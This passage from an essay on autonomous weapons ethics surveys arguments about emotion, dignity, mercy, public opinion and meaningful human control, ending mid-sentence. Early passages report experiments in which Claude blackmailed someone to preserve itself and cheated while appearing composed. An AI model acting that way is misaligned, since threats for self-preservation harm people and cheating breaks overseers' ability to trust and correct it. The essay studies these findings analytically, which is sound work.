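Philosophers have worried that a robot with rules but no feelings would be dangerous in the way a psychopath is. It could have a rule against killing civilians and still be indifferent to their deaths, so nothing would restrain it in situations the rules didn't cover. Arkin's governor, for example, treats an attack on a hospital the same way as an attack outside the permitted zone, as a failed check.

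Nerantzi thinks AI systems resemble psychopaths in that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and both can pursue a goal effectively. The comparison is with controlled, strategic psychopaths, not impulsive ones. But psychopaths are conscious and can choose their own goals, while AI systems are usually designed to work towards goals that someone gave them.

Because of that difference, the danger comes mainly from whoever writes the governor's rules and gives the orders. A psychopath who cheats a pensioner wants the money, but the governor has no desires, so it has no selfish reason to break its rules. Claude's blackmail looks more like the popular image of a psychopath, because the assistant threatened someone to save itself. The blackmail was cold-blooded when the researchers suppressed "nervous", but it became more frequent when they amplified "desperate", which is hardly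 cold-blooded.

One answer to the worry is to build robots that learn to appear to have moral emotions, since people also have to judge each other's feelings by appearances. But people have similar bodies and brains, which gives them some reason to think that a frightened face means fear. Claude has cheated while appearing composed, which suggests that appearances are a worse guide to what is happening inside a machine. Anthropic also warns that training a model not to show emotion might teach it to hide the underlying state.

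### Whether a machine could feel

On one view, feeling requires a living body that can be well or ill. An animal's pain and fear concern threats to its survival, and a machine that can't be well or ill has nothing for such feelings to concern. When Arkin's helicopter reached 100 points of guilt, it lost the use of its weapons, but this didn't matter to it as a loss would matter to an animal. Nerantzi also argues that moral emotions require sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and that understanding harm requires experience of pain, but doesn't base this argument on having a body.

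On the rival view, a system has emotions if it is organised in the right way, whatever it is made of. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, defends this view with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If reptiles and molluscs can feel pain, then pain can't be identical to a particular chemical state of the human brain. Lim adds that aeroplanes really fly although they don't flap their wings, and thinks silicon might likewise really have emotions.

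Putnam's animals are all alive, so they show only that feeling doesn't require a human brain. The comparison with flight works if having an emotion depends on what a system does. But a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and the comparison can't show whether feeling is more like flight or digestion. People who think feeling requires a living body still have to explain why a machine with exactly the same organisation as an animal would feel nothing.

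Neither side has a test that the other would accept. Even if organisation is enough, existing machines may not have the right kind. A single guilt variable is almost certainly not enough, and Anthropic's experiments were not designed to test whether Claude's states are sufficient.

### Lim's four reasons

Lim disputes an argument from dignity: a weapon without emotion cannot grasp the gravity of killing, so it kills disrespectfully, and killing someone disrespectfully is wrong. Lim gives four reasons why the capacity for emotion cannot be the morally relevant difference between people and weapons.

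A bombing victim may not care whether the attacker is a person or a robot. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that the terror is the same either way. Lim rightly doubts this reasoning. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme, and the producers humiliate him even while he is happy. If people can suffer an indignity without noticing it, the victim's experience does not settle whether being attacked by a robot is an indignity.

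Some human soldiers also lack the relevant emotions, and few have time in battle to reflect on the value of each life, so a rule that required such emotion might forbid human soldiers as well as robots. This is a strong objection to the view that every killing must involve the right feeling. A defender of dignity could reply that soldiers are at least capable of that feeling and that we can blame them when they fail to have it. The defender would then have to explain how a capacity the soldier never used makes a killing respectful.

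Emotion can also cause disrespectful killings. Lim cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that emotion may explain why an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun in 2007. This matters if premise 1 is about outcomes, meaning who makes fewer mistakes. It weakens the dignity argument less, because that argument claims only that a respectful killing requires emotion, not that emotion guarantees one.

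Finally, Lim argues that machines might have emotions themselves. Part of the support for this is that machines have mastered one clearly specified task after another, including chess and Go. That record is a good reason to expect functional emotions, but it is little evidence that machines could feel, because nobody knows how to specify feeling as a task. Even if Lim is right about what is possible, the prospect of weapons that feel would not make killings by today's weapons respectful.

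So Lim's best argument is the one about human soldiers, which doesn't depend on any prediction about technology. It shows that critics can't demand more feeling from a weapon than from a soldier, though it doesn't show that either kills respectfully.

### Which version of premise 3 survives

Machines can recognise and express emotion, so premise 3 is false if "emotion" means only that. It is also false if "emotion" means an internal state that influences choices as an emotion would. Arkin's team built a crude state of this kind, and Claude acquired many through training.

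Researchers don't yet know whether functional emotions can give a machine good judgment. Amplifying "calm" stopped the blackmail, but blackmail was clearly wrong in that scenario. Neither Arkin's simulation nor Anthropic's experiments tested whether such states improve close decisions about killing. Researchers could test this by comparing a system's decisions in unfamiliar cases with and without these states. For decisions about proportionality, they would also need an agreed standard of good decisions, which experts have not supplied.

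Whether a machine can feel emotion depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Someone who believes that feeling requires a living body can defend premise 3 however well machines perform. But the argument for human judgment works only if "emotion" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If premise 3 is only about felt emotion, then premise 2 must be that judgment requires felt emotion, which the studies of patients and soldiers do not show.

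## Objections that remain if the machine decides well

Suppose engineers build a weapon that recognises surrender as reliably as a careful soldier does and spares civilians about as often as a careful commander would. Anyone who wanted human judgment only for its results would have no reason to object. People who hold the process reading of premise 1 would still object, because they think the way a decision to kill is made can make the killing wrong, even if a careful person would have killed the same man.

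### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument that doesn't depend on their argument from codifiability. They imagine a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. An army made up mostly of that group invades his country, so he enlists. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy combatants, but he kills every one of them out of hatred. Many readers will feel that something is wrong with these killings, although a decent soldier might have killed the same men. A similar case is a sociopath who follows the same rules but feels nothing about the deaths.

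Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because it can't act for moral reasons even if it always does what those reasons require. If we would rather send a decent soldier than either of these men, we also have a reason to prefer the decent soldier to the machine.

The examples don't isolate motive. A commander has practical grounds for not wanting a racist soldier in the platoon, since that soldier will probably stop obeying the rules once nobody is watching. Purves and his colleagues stipulate that the soldier obeys them, but readers may find it hard to set the worry aside. If that worry explains their reaction, the reaction is weak evidence about a machine that would follow the rules unobserved. Motive is also irrelevant here under the law of war. A soldier who kills an enemy combatant out of hatred commits no crime if the killing was otherwise lawful.

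The relevant reasons may also belong to someone other than the machine. An artillery shell has no reasons for acting, but nobody objects to that, because the gunner has reasons. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to stop an invading column also has a reason, and it may be as good as the gunner's. But the commander has no reason for killing the particular driver the weapon selects, because the commander doesn't know that the driver exists. This suggests that the objection is really more about the lack of attention to the individual than about motive.

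The argument might also rule out too much, since a driverless car that has to swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid several has no moral reasons either. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns answers a similar comparison by saying that engineers design cars to avoid such harm and weapons to inflict it. That is a good reason to demand more of weapons than of cars, but it doesn't show that we should demand a motive.

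### Dignity

Heyns focuses his objection of principle on people whom soldiers may lawfully kill, such as enemy fighters. The law no longer protects them from attack, but he argues that they keep their dignity, meaning their claim to be taken seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals.

Heyns first objects that nobody considers the individual, because whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon decides in advance, based on hypothetical situations. He compares this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature rules that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die and the judge can't consider the individual defendant. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of the people on board.

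According to Heyns, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly requires a person to deliberate before using lethal force. On this view, people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they have no such authority to delegate to a machine.

The second complaint is that the weapon treats its target as an object to destroy. A machine doesn't understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one, and the target has nobody to appeal to. Heyns extends this to courts and argues that even if lawyers couldn't tell a computer's rulings from a judge's, people would still believe that computers can't dispense justice.

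The usual reply to the dignity objection is that shells and mines don't understand what a life is either. The comparison with shells misses Heyns's point, because he grants that the same rocket might kill the target whether a person or a machine chose him, and objects only to the machine making that choice. Mines are a better comparison, because a mine kills whoever treads on it and nobody has picked that person out. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they go on maiming civilians long after a war. Someone who thinks mines are also an affront to dignity can accept the comparison. But anti-tank mines remain legal, and hardly anyone says they violate the dignity of tank crews.

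The objection that human killing in war is rarely respectful is harder to answer. Lim raised it about soldiers who feel nothing or have no time to reflect. Heyns concedes that many targets have no real chance of appealing to anyone, but he answers that the chance has never been completely excluded. He argues that removing it would take away a hope that matters to everyone who knows they might one day be a target, and would make the world "a bleaker place".

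An infantryman under shellfire has very little of this hope, since the gunner ten miles away can neither see nor hear him. If his death is still dignified, it can only be because a person chose where the shells would land, but a person also chooses where to send an autonomous weapon. Heyns partly accepts this. He doesn't demand deliberation before every shot, and he thinks there could be enough human control over a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a person has identified. So the dispute is partly over how specific the human decision has to be.

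Heyns also accepts that if autonomous weapons came to surpass soldiers, a ban would lead to some deaths that the weapons would have avoided. He compares such a ban with the ban on torture and the limits on mass surveillance, which stand even where torture could save lives or surveillance could expose a terrorist plot. He says the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival.

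The comparison with torture is weak because a ban on torture spares the prisoner something terrible, while a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't spare the enemy fighter, whom a soldier may kill instead. It also harms civilians whom the more accurate weapon would have missed. Heyns denies that the choice is simply between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity, because machines will still make errors and it may be unclear who answers for them. Those problems are serious, but they belong to the outcome and answerability readings. An objection based on dignity alone has to justify the civilian deaths, and many people will think it can't.

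Pope Leo XIV holds a religious version of the position. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, so the argument doesn't depend on how well a machine performs. That is a firmer basis for believers than an appeal to hope, but it gives other people no reason to agree. The Pope's demand for oversight is also less strict than Asaro's demand, since an officer can oversee a weapon without deliberating about any particular killing.

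### Mercy and refusal

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at fascists, and that such a man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Heyns gives another example. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied bomber. He could have shot it down and qualified for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

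In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their case against autonomous weapons on Orwell's story and others like it. They accept for the sake of argument that such weapons may follow the law of war better than soldiers do, but they worry that the weapons would do nothing beyond following it.

Shany and Shereshevsky rely on a capacity more basic than compassion, the ability to choose not to use force that the law allows. A soldier may hold back out of pity, on principle or from "sheer whim". Even a soldier whose whole platoon is urging him to fire has what they call the formal ability to refuse. They see some merit in the argument that Orwell and Stigler showed compassion and that machines have none, but they don't rely on it, because anyone who gives soldiers credit for compassion must also count their anger and cruelty.

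One argument for preserving a soldier's ability to decline to fire is based on dignity, which is connected with people's sense that they partly shape their own lives. A soldier who can decline is more than a part in a machine, and a target who knows this has some hope of being spared. On this view, that dignity and hope disappear once a weapon makes the final decision.

The other reason is that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many of these targets alone. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons could end this restraint by attacking every legitimate target all the time. A war fought that way could be far more destructive even if nobody broke the law.

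Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about dignity doesn't depend on emotion, so evidence about soldiers' rage doesn't weaken it. But the ability to choose, without emotion, may not be enough for dignity. Suppose an engineer adds a random-number generator that makes the weapon spare one lawful target in twenty. The result of an attack is no longer fixed and the target has some grounds for hope, yet hardly anyone would say that the engineer had restored the target's dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that a random number isn't a choice, but to the target a soldier's whim looks much the same. If Orwell's choice to spare the runner was different because he recognised him as a fellow human being, then the argument depends on that recognition, and so on emotion or something close to it.

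Machines also seem unlikely to predetermine the course of a battle. Heyns raises nearly the opposite objection, that a weapon which learns may respond to the chaos of war in ways its makers can't foresee.

The argument about the law's structure is more persuasive because it concerns how many people would die. But it rests on a prediction about how armies would set up their weapons. A commander could send a weapon to attack only vehicles, or program it to stop firing when the enemy retreats. Shany and Shereshevsky agree that weapons that held back as people do would weaken this part of their case, though they see little sign that states plan to build them. They are less sure that such weapons would answer the argument about choice, since a programmer would have written the restraint too.

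Shany and Shereshevsky's objection relies on formal choice, so they say it doesn't carry over to systems that only recommend targets. An officer who approves a recommendation could have refused it, even if officers usually defer to the system. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a description of work with the US targeting programme Project Maven, in which a person could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The officer can still formally refuse, but there seems to be little opportunity for mercy at that speed. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that there may be other objections to these systems, such as poor accuracy.

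They accept that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, this could outweigh their objection about the loss of choice, but they want a state that plans to use such weapons to make that case first.

### Judges who could stand in the defendant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect machines to outperform people eventually, so they defend human judges and jurors on grounds that don't depend on machines' mistakes. They argue from democratic equality that whoever judges a citizen should be someone whom others could judge in the same way.

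Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that citizens govern themselves when the people who judge could also be judged. A juror who votes to convict a woman of theft lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it. Knowing this may make the juror more careful, but the argument doesn't depend on that. They say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it also has robot defendants, because a machine with no liberty to lose can't take part in this arrangement.

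Even when the judge is human, the reversal of roles is often only theoretical. A judge on a good salary is unlikely to apply for housing benefit, yet may rule on a claim for it. The theory can allow for this if it requires only that judge and claimant live under the same law, but that may not reassure the claimant. Citizens could also vote to adopt sentencing software, knowing that it would apply to all of them. They would be governing themselves by voting, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to explain why citizens must also govern themselves in each courtroom.

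The argument applies poorly to war, because enemies aren't fellow citizens. The risk at the checkpoint is roughly reciprocal, because the man approaching might shoot the soldier. A drone pilot on another continent runs no such risk, so a strict demand for reciprocity would rule out drones and long-range missiles as well as autonomous weapons. Heyns mentions the view that people may kill only while they put themselves at risk, but Schwarz and Renic say that few if any critics of autonomous weapons insist on it.

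The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have any general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for one:

- People might decide more accurately than machines.
- Those affected have an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons.
- Machine decisions might not be properly reasoned or tailored to the individual.
- Machine decisions might harm third parties.

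Huq concludes that none of these objections supports a general right to a human decision. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would address problems such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. That right would give a benefits claimant grounds to challenge a bad system, whereas under a right to a human decision, the case might simply go to a careless official.

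Someone can accept Huq's conclusion and still think criminal conviction is a special case. Asaro goes further and says justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes", in a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote. Heyns calls it unthinkable for a computer to have the final say on a prison sentence. Both statements express a strong conviction but give little explanation for it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer an explanation, but it covers only decisions among people who live as equals under the same law.

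### Heller and his critics

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that objections of this kind idealise humans. He criticises the claims that only humans have morality, suffer, take risks or can kill with dignity. He replies that real soldiers are overconfident, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and stereotype. Training people to reason statistically has had some success, but only on simple tasks. Heller also says that anyone who counts the compassion soldiers might show must count the occasions when they show none and deliberately kill a civilian.

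Heller also denies that a machine decides to kill in anything like the human sense. People decide which kinds of person and object the weapon will attack, and it carries out their decision. He thinks this has precedents. The CAPTOR naval mine, for example, waits underwater and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot into a place where the enemy may be, without knowing whom they might hit.

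His most general objection is that arguments from duty or dignity would ban autonomous weapons even if the weapons reduced civilian deaths. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" because he expects machines to comply with the law better than soldiers do.

Schwarz and Renic, who both belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, published a reply in 2025. They say that no critic they know of relies on people being even mostly good. The law of war, they argue, developed around human beings and their failings, on the assumption that whoever kills can understand the act and take responsibility for it. A soldier who fires into a wood may not know who is there but does know what it means to kill someone. They add that it makes no difference whether the machine "decides" in the human sense, because it takes over a role that used to require human judgment.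 They also point out that Heller admits nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will attack.

This answers the charge of idealising people, since even a biased and frightened soldier understands what killing is. Heller's point about civilian deaths is also less damaging than it sounds, because any objection that doesn't depend on results will sometimes forbid the option with the best results. But Schwarz and Renic don't explain why the killer's understanding should matter to the person killed when it doesn't change what the killer does.

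Much of Schwarz and Renic's reply to Heller concerns performance, and it shows that some of his evidence is weak. His figure of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects comes from a company's own material. His figure of nearly 95% for detecting weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic are right that neither figure is much evidence of how well machines would decide on a battlefield. But better tests could settle that question in Heller's favour, and the objection about understanding would remain whatever the results.

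### Public conscience and a survey in nine countries

Several of these arguments appeal to a feeling that killing by machine is wrong. Heyns says that the strength of people's intuitive reactions "cannot be ignored", and Shany and Shereshevsky say their account of choice explains much of the moral intuition against autonomous weapons. Such feelings might count under a provision in the law of war.

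One objection rests on the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In outline, it provides that where no treaty rule covers a case, people keep the protection of established custom, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". States repeated the idea in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Since no treaty specifies whether a machine may select human targets, an opponent of autonomous weapons can argue that the clause fills the gap and requires human control.

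Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some treat it as a source of legal obligations, while others think it is mostly a reminder to states that conduct isn't permitted just because no rule forbids it. Shany and Shereshevsky think that the principle of humanity behind it could support a requirement of human control, but they are wary of using it that way. In 2009 the ICRC drew on the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue that soldiers should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states and commentators largely rejected the idea. Where the law has gaps, military lawyers could also use general principles to justify more harm, by appealing to military necessity.

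For these reasons Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new treaty rule. Without one, they argue, human rights law should govern this question because the law of war doesn't deal with what autonomous weapons do to human dignity. They acknowledge that states may not accept this.

If "public conscience" means what people actually think, surveys are relevant evidence. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report one that the polling company Ipsos carried out online between January and March 2026, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also said how far they agreed that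 no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a person controls it. These are some of the average scores:

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | Autonomous system destroys enemy units | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
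| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the UK. On average, people in the other eight countries leaned slightly towards accepting a system that seems to decide on life and death without human control, although people in all nine agreed that machines should never do this.

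The question's wording may explain part of this. It describes a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", so some respondents may have pictured missiles or empty vehicles. Others may hold the principle but make an exception when their own country is under attack, which would be understandable in Taiwan.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for the autonomous system was the expectation that AI in general would benefit society. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy went with lower support, but this link was only about a quarter as strong. Across all six uses combined, such opposition was almost unrelated to support. People who favoured military force were more supportive, and so, unexpectedly, were people who saw AI as risky. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some in this last group may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because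 its enemies will.

The averages may overstate support because people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China. The sample covered only internet users. It also left out Ukraine, where people have lived with these weapons, and other countries important to military AI, including Russia, Israel and India.

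The survey shows that unease about machines killing without human control is widespread and not confined to campaigners or Western democracies. A government that ignored it would be taking a political risk. The survey is much less useful as evidence under the Martens Clause, because a lawyer could cite the last column of the table to support a ban and the middle column to oppose one. No survey could show that the unease is justified. If opinion settled what dignity requires, a successful advertising campaign could make killing by machine dignified. People's views of the autonomous system were also most closely correlated with their views of AI in general, so a few more years of useful chatbots might change the "public conscience" even if nobody had reconsidered the use of AI in war.

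## What would make human control meaningful

An army could have people supply the judgment instead of building it into a machine. A weapon at the checkpoint might show an operator its camera picture and fire only when the operator presses a button. The operator would decide whether the man with his hands half raised is surrendering. But the button guarantees very little, because the operator might have one second to look, or a blurred picture, or no idea what the software has left out. Supporters of this approach therefore ask for "meaningful" human control, but they disagree about what that requires.

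### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 made "meaningful human control" central to the debate. From 2013 it published papers arguing that international law should require such control over every individual attack. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check that new weapons are lawful (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019).

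The phrase "meaningful human control" interested many governments at once, unlike the campaign for a ban. Anyone can understand it, and diplomats can use it to discuss how much control people should have without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. It is also vague enough for governments to support it while disagreeing about what makes control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "constructive ambiguity".

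Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked for an answer in what supporters of the phrase had said and in how armies use existing weapons. They reported in Just Security that supporters had three worries: that nobody would be accountable for a death, that people would shift moral responsibility for killing onto machines, and that weapons would run out of control. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that control is meaningful if:

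1. operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
2. they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful
3. engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

In a statement the next month, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), presented such ideas as a description of how people control weapons that aren't autonomous. It took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

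The conditions describe good existing practice, so ordinary artillery can meet them even if the gunner never sees the people the shell will kill. The conditions rule out careless use of a weapon but don't require anyone to weigh an individual's death.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who stops for a child on the crossing, and would have driven on if the road had been empty, has this kind of control, but a driver whose foot hits the brake during a seizure doesn't, even if the car stops in the same place.

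Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to people and machines working together and set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". One way to test this is to change the reasons and see whether the system behaves differently. Suppose a weapon is flying towards a tank when an ambulance pulls up beside the tank. The weapon tracks the reason to spare the ambulance if it turns away, but not if it carries on as before.

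Tracing means that the system's action must lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it, and who both understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. An engineer who understands the software but thinks responsibility lies entirely with the army wouldn't be enough, nor would a commander who accepts responsibility for a weapon without understanding it.

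*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and intentions, and less on the causal connection engineers usually mean by control, like the one between a steering wheel and the front wheels. A system can therefore satisfy tracking with nobody present. A commander might, for example, send an armed drone after one particular warship and go to bed. The drone will turn back if the ship surrenders, if a fishing boat comes alongside, or if it can't confirm that it has found the right ship. If it does this reliably, every change that would matter to the commander changes what the drone does, even though the commander is asleep. By contrast, an operator who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on is present for every shot, but nothing about the target affects the decision.

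However, the sleeping commander's drone needs to recognise a surrender, which is a large part of the judgment that people were supposed to supply. Tracking without a person therefore raises the problem of building judgment into the machine again.

Someone also has to decide whose reasons the system should track. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision software, points out that this means choosing the norms and values the system will follow. Neither tracking reasons nor training on officers' past decisions can settle whether a strict or a lenient commander's values are right.

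The choice matters even more when the person in control has terrible reasons. According to Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’* (2026), a Russian drone chased a 52-year-old vegetable seller through a market in Kherson in August 2026. He held up a handful of garlic to the camera to show that he was a trader. The operator, watching live, detonated the drone anyway and injured him. Tracking could mean following the operator's own reasons, which the drone did perfectly, or responding to the reasons that really count, such as the man's being a civilian, which it failed to do because the operator ignored them. Only the second meaning would make meaningful control a safeguard for people like him, and it requires good judgment as well as control.

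### Control that varies with the weapon and its task

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must play three roles. People must act as a fail-safe, stopping a weapon that is about to hit civilians. They must "attract" accountability, so that a court can hold someone criminally responsible. And they must be the moral agents who make any decision to take a life, rather than leaving it to a machine. These roles correspond closely to the outcome, answerability and process readings of premise 1, which explains why one person pressing a button may satisfy some critics and not others.

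Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard for all weapons. The Dutch government has argued that people exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may be true when the target is a bunker whose position is known, but when a weapon circles for hours looking for targets, the situation can change after launch. At the other extreme, a rule against all autonomy would forbid anti-missile guns, which hardly anyone objects to.

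They propose rules that match the degree of control to what the weapon is attacking, where it operates and how it works. Civilians nearby, software that learns, and drones that act as a swarm are all reasons to demand more control. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
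3. A program selects a target but attacks only if a person approves.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, following goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive weapon that fires only at objects such as missiles. Level 3 might be enough if people chose the target in advance and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Level 3 might also be enough for attacking people in a desert or on the high seas, because somebody would still check whether they were wounded or surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so limited that the operator is really the one choosing the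 target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish between two uses of guided missiles. If an operator fires several missiles at a line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has still chosen the targets. But Britain's Brimstone missile can also search for targets inside a "kill box", an area that an operator marks out. Even if the operator is convinced that the box contains enemy vehicles, the missile picks which one to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not allow it as an exception. An early version of Brimstone could work only in this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

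### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

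According to Meduza (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers inside, so they could see the terrain pictures the drones used for navigation and code showing what kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack. This assessment is Ukrainian, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it (Outlook India, 2026).

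Both armies already used AI in a more limited way. An operator picks out a target and software follows it for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In Zaporizhzhia, no operator picked out the object. Accounts differ on how much the operators did specify. Kramer says that they sent the drone to the station, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, says that they programmed it to destroy propane tanks there. These may be two descriptions of the same thing, since training a drone to recognise propane tanks is one way of ordering it to attack them. If the reports are right, the decisions divided roughly like this:

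| People decided | No person decided |
|---|---|
| to attack this petrol station | which object at the station to hit |
| which kinds of object the software would recognise | the exact moment and angle of the strike |
| to launch an armed drone at a city | whether to go ahead with people sheltering nearby |
| to do so without a radio link | to hit the flats or kill these three people |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear the building on its way in and never reached its target. It didn't mistake a student for a soldier, and a piloted drone can hit the wrong building too. Humans made the most questionable choice in the table, which was to target a petrol station in a city, normally a civilian object. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at such objects.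 Without a radio link, nobody had the chance to see the people by the wall and break off the attack, a chance that the operator in Kherson had with the vegetable seller and didn't take.

Control over the drone did not meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. Launching it was a conscious decision, but the operators could not see who was near the station when it arrived. The system was also experimental, and the attack seems to have been part of its testing.

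The drone probably failed the tracking condition as well. Nearby civilians were an obvious reason to turn away, and the published descriptions of its code include target recognition but nothing that would have made it spare bystanders. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on facts that are not public. Somebody in the Russian army or at the manufacturer may have understood how likely the drone was to crash into a building, known that they would be responsible, and launched it anyway. That would satisfy the tracing condition but also make the attack worse.

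The result is clearest under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, because this was an attack at level 5, in a city, by software that had learned to recognise its targets, and none of their exceptions applies. An operator who fires at a line of tanks has identified them, but nobody in contact with the drone could check what was at the petrol station or next to it. This difference weakens the possible defence that the station is such a small area that choosing it amounted to choosing the tanks.

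The accounts would disagree about a better drone. Suppose it reliably cleared buildings, turned back whenever it saw a civilian, and was sent to attack a military fuel depot. Suppose also that its commander understood it and accepted responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions could then be met without a radio link, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object that nobody could stop the drone. Someone who cares only about civilian deaths might question whether a human veto would add anything.

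Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that machines and people make different mistakes. Researchers have caused image recognition systems to mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, errors a person would notice at once. So even if a machine does better on average, a person might prevent some of its worst errors. That is a good reason to keep a supervisor if supervisors catch such errors and don't add too many of their own, which experiments on operators can test.

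### Schwarz on the operator's moral agency

These accounts mostly treat a weapon as a tool people use for their own purposes. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz argues that working through AI changes how people decide, so an operator may be unable to supply the judgment the machine lacks.

Schwarz also starts from Fischer and Ravizza. To act as moral agents, operators must see themselves as such, know enough to foresee what might happen, and reach their decisions by a process that is their own. Schwarz thinks AI interferes with this in three ways:

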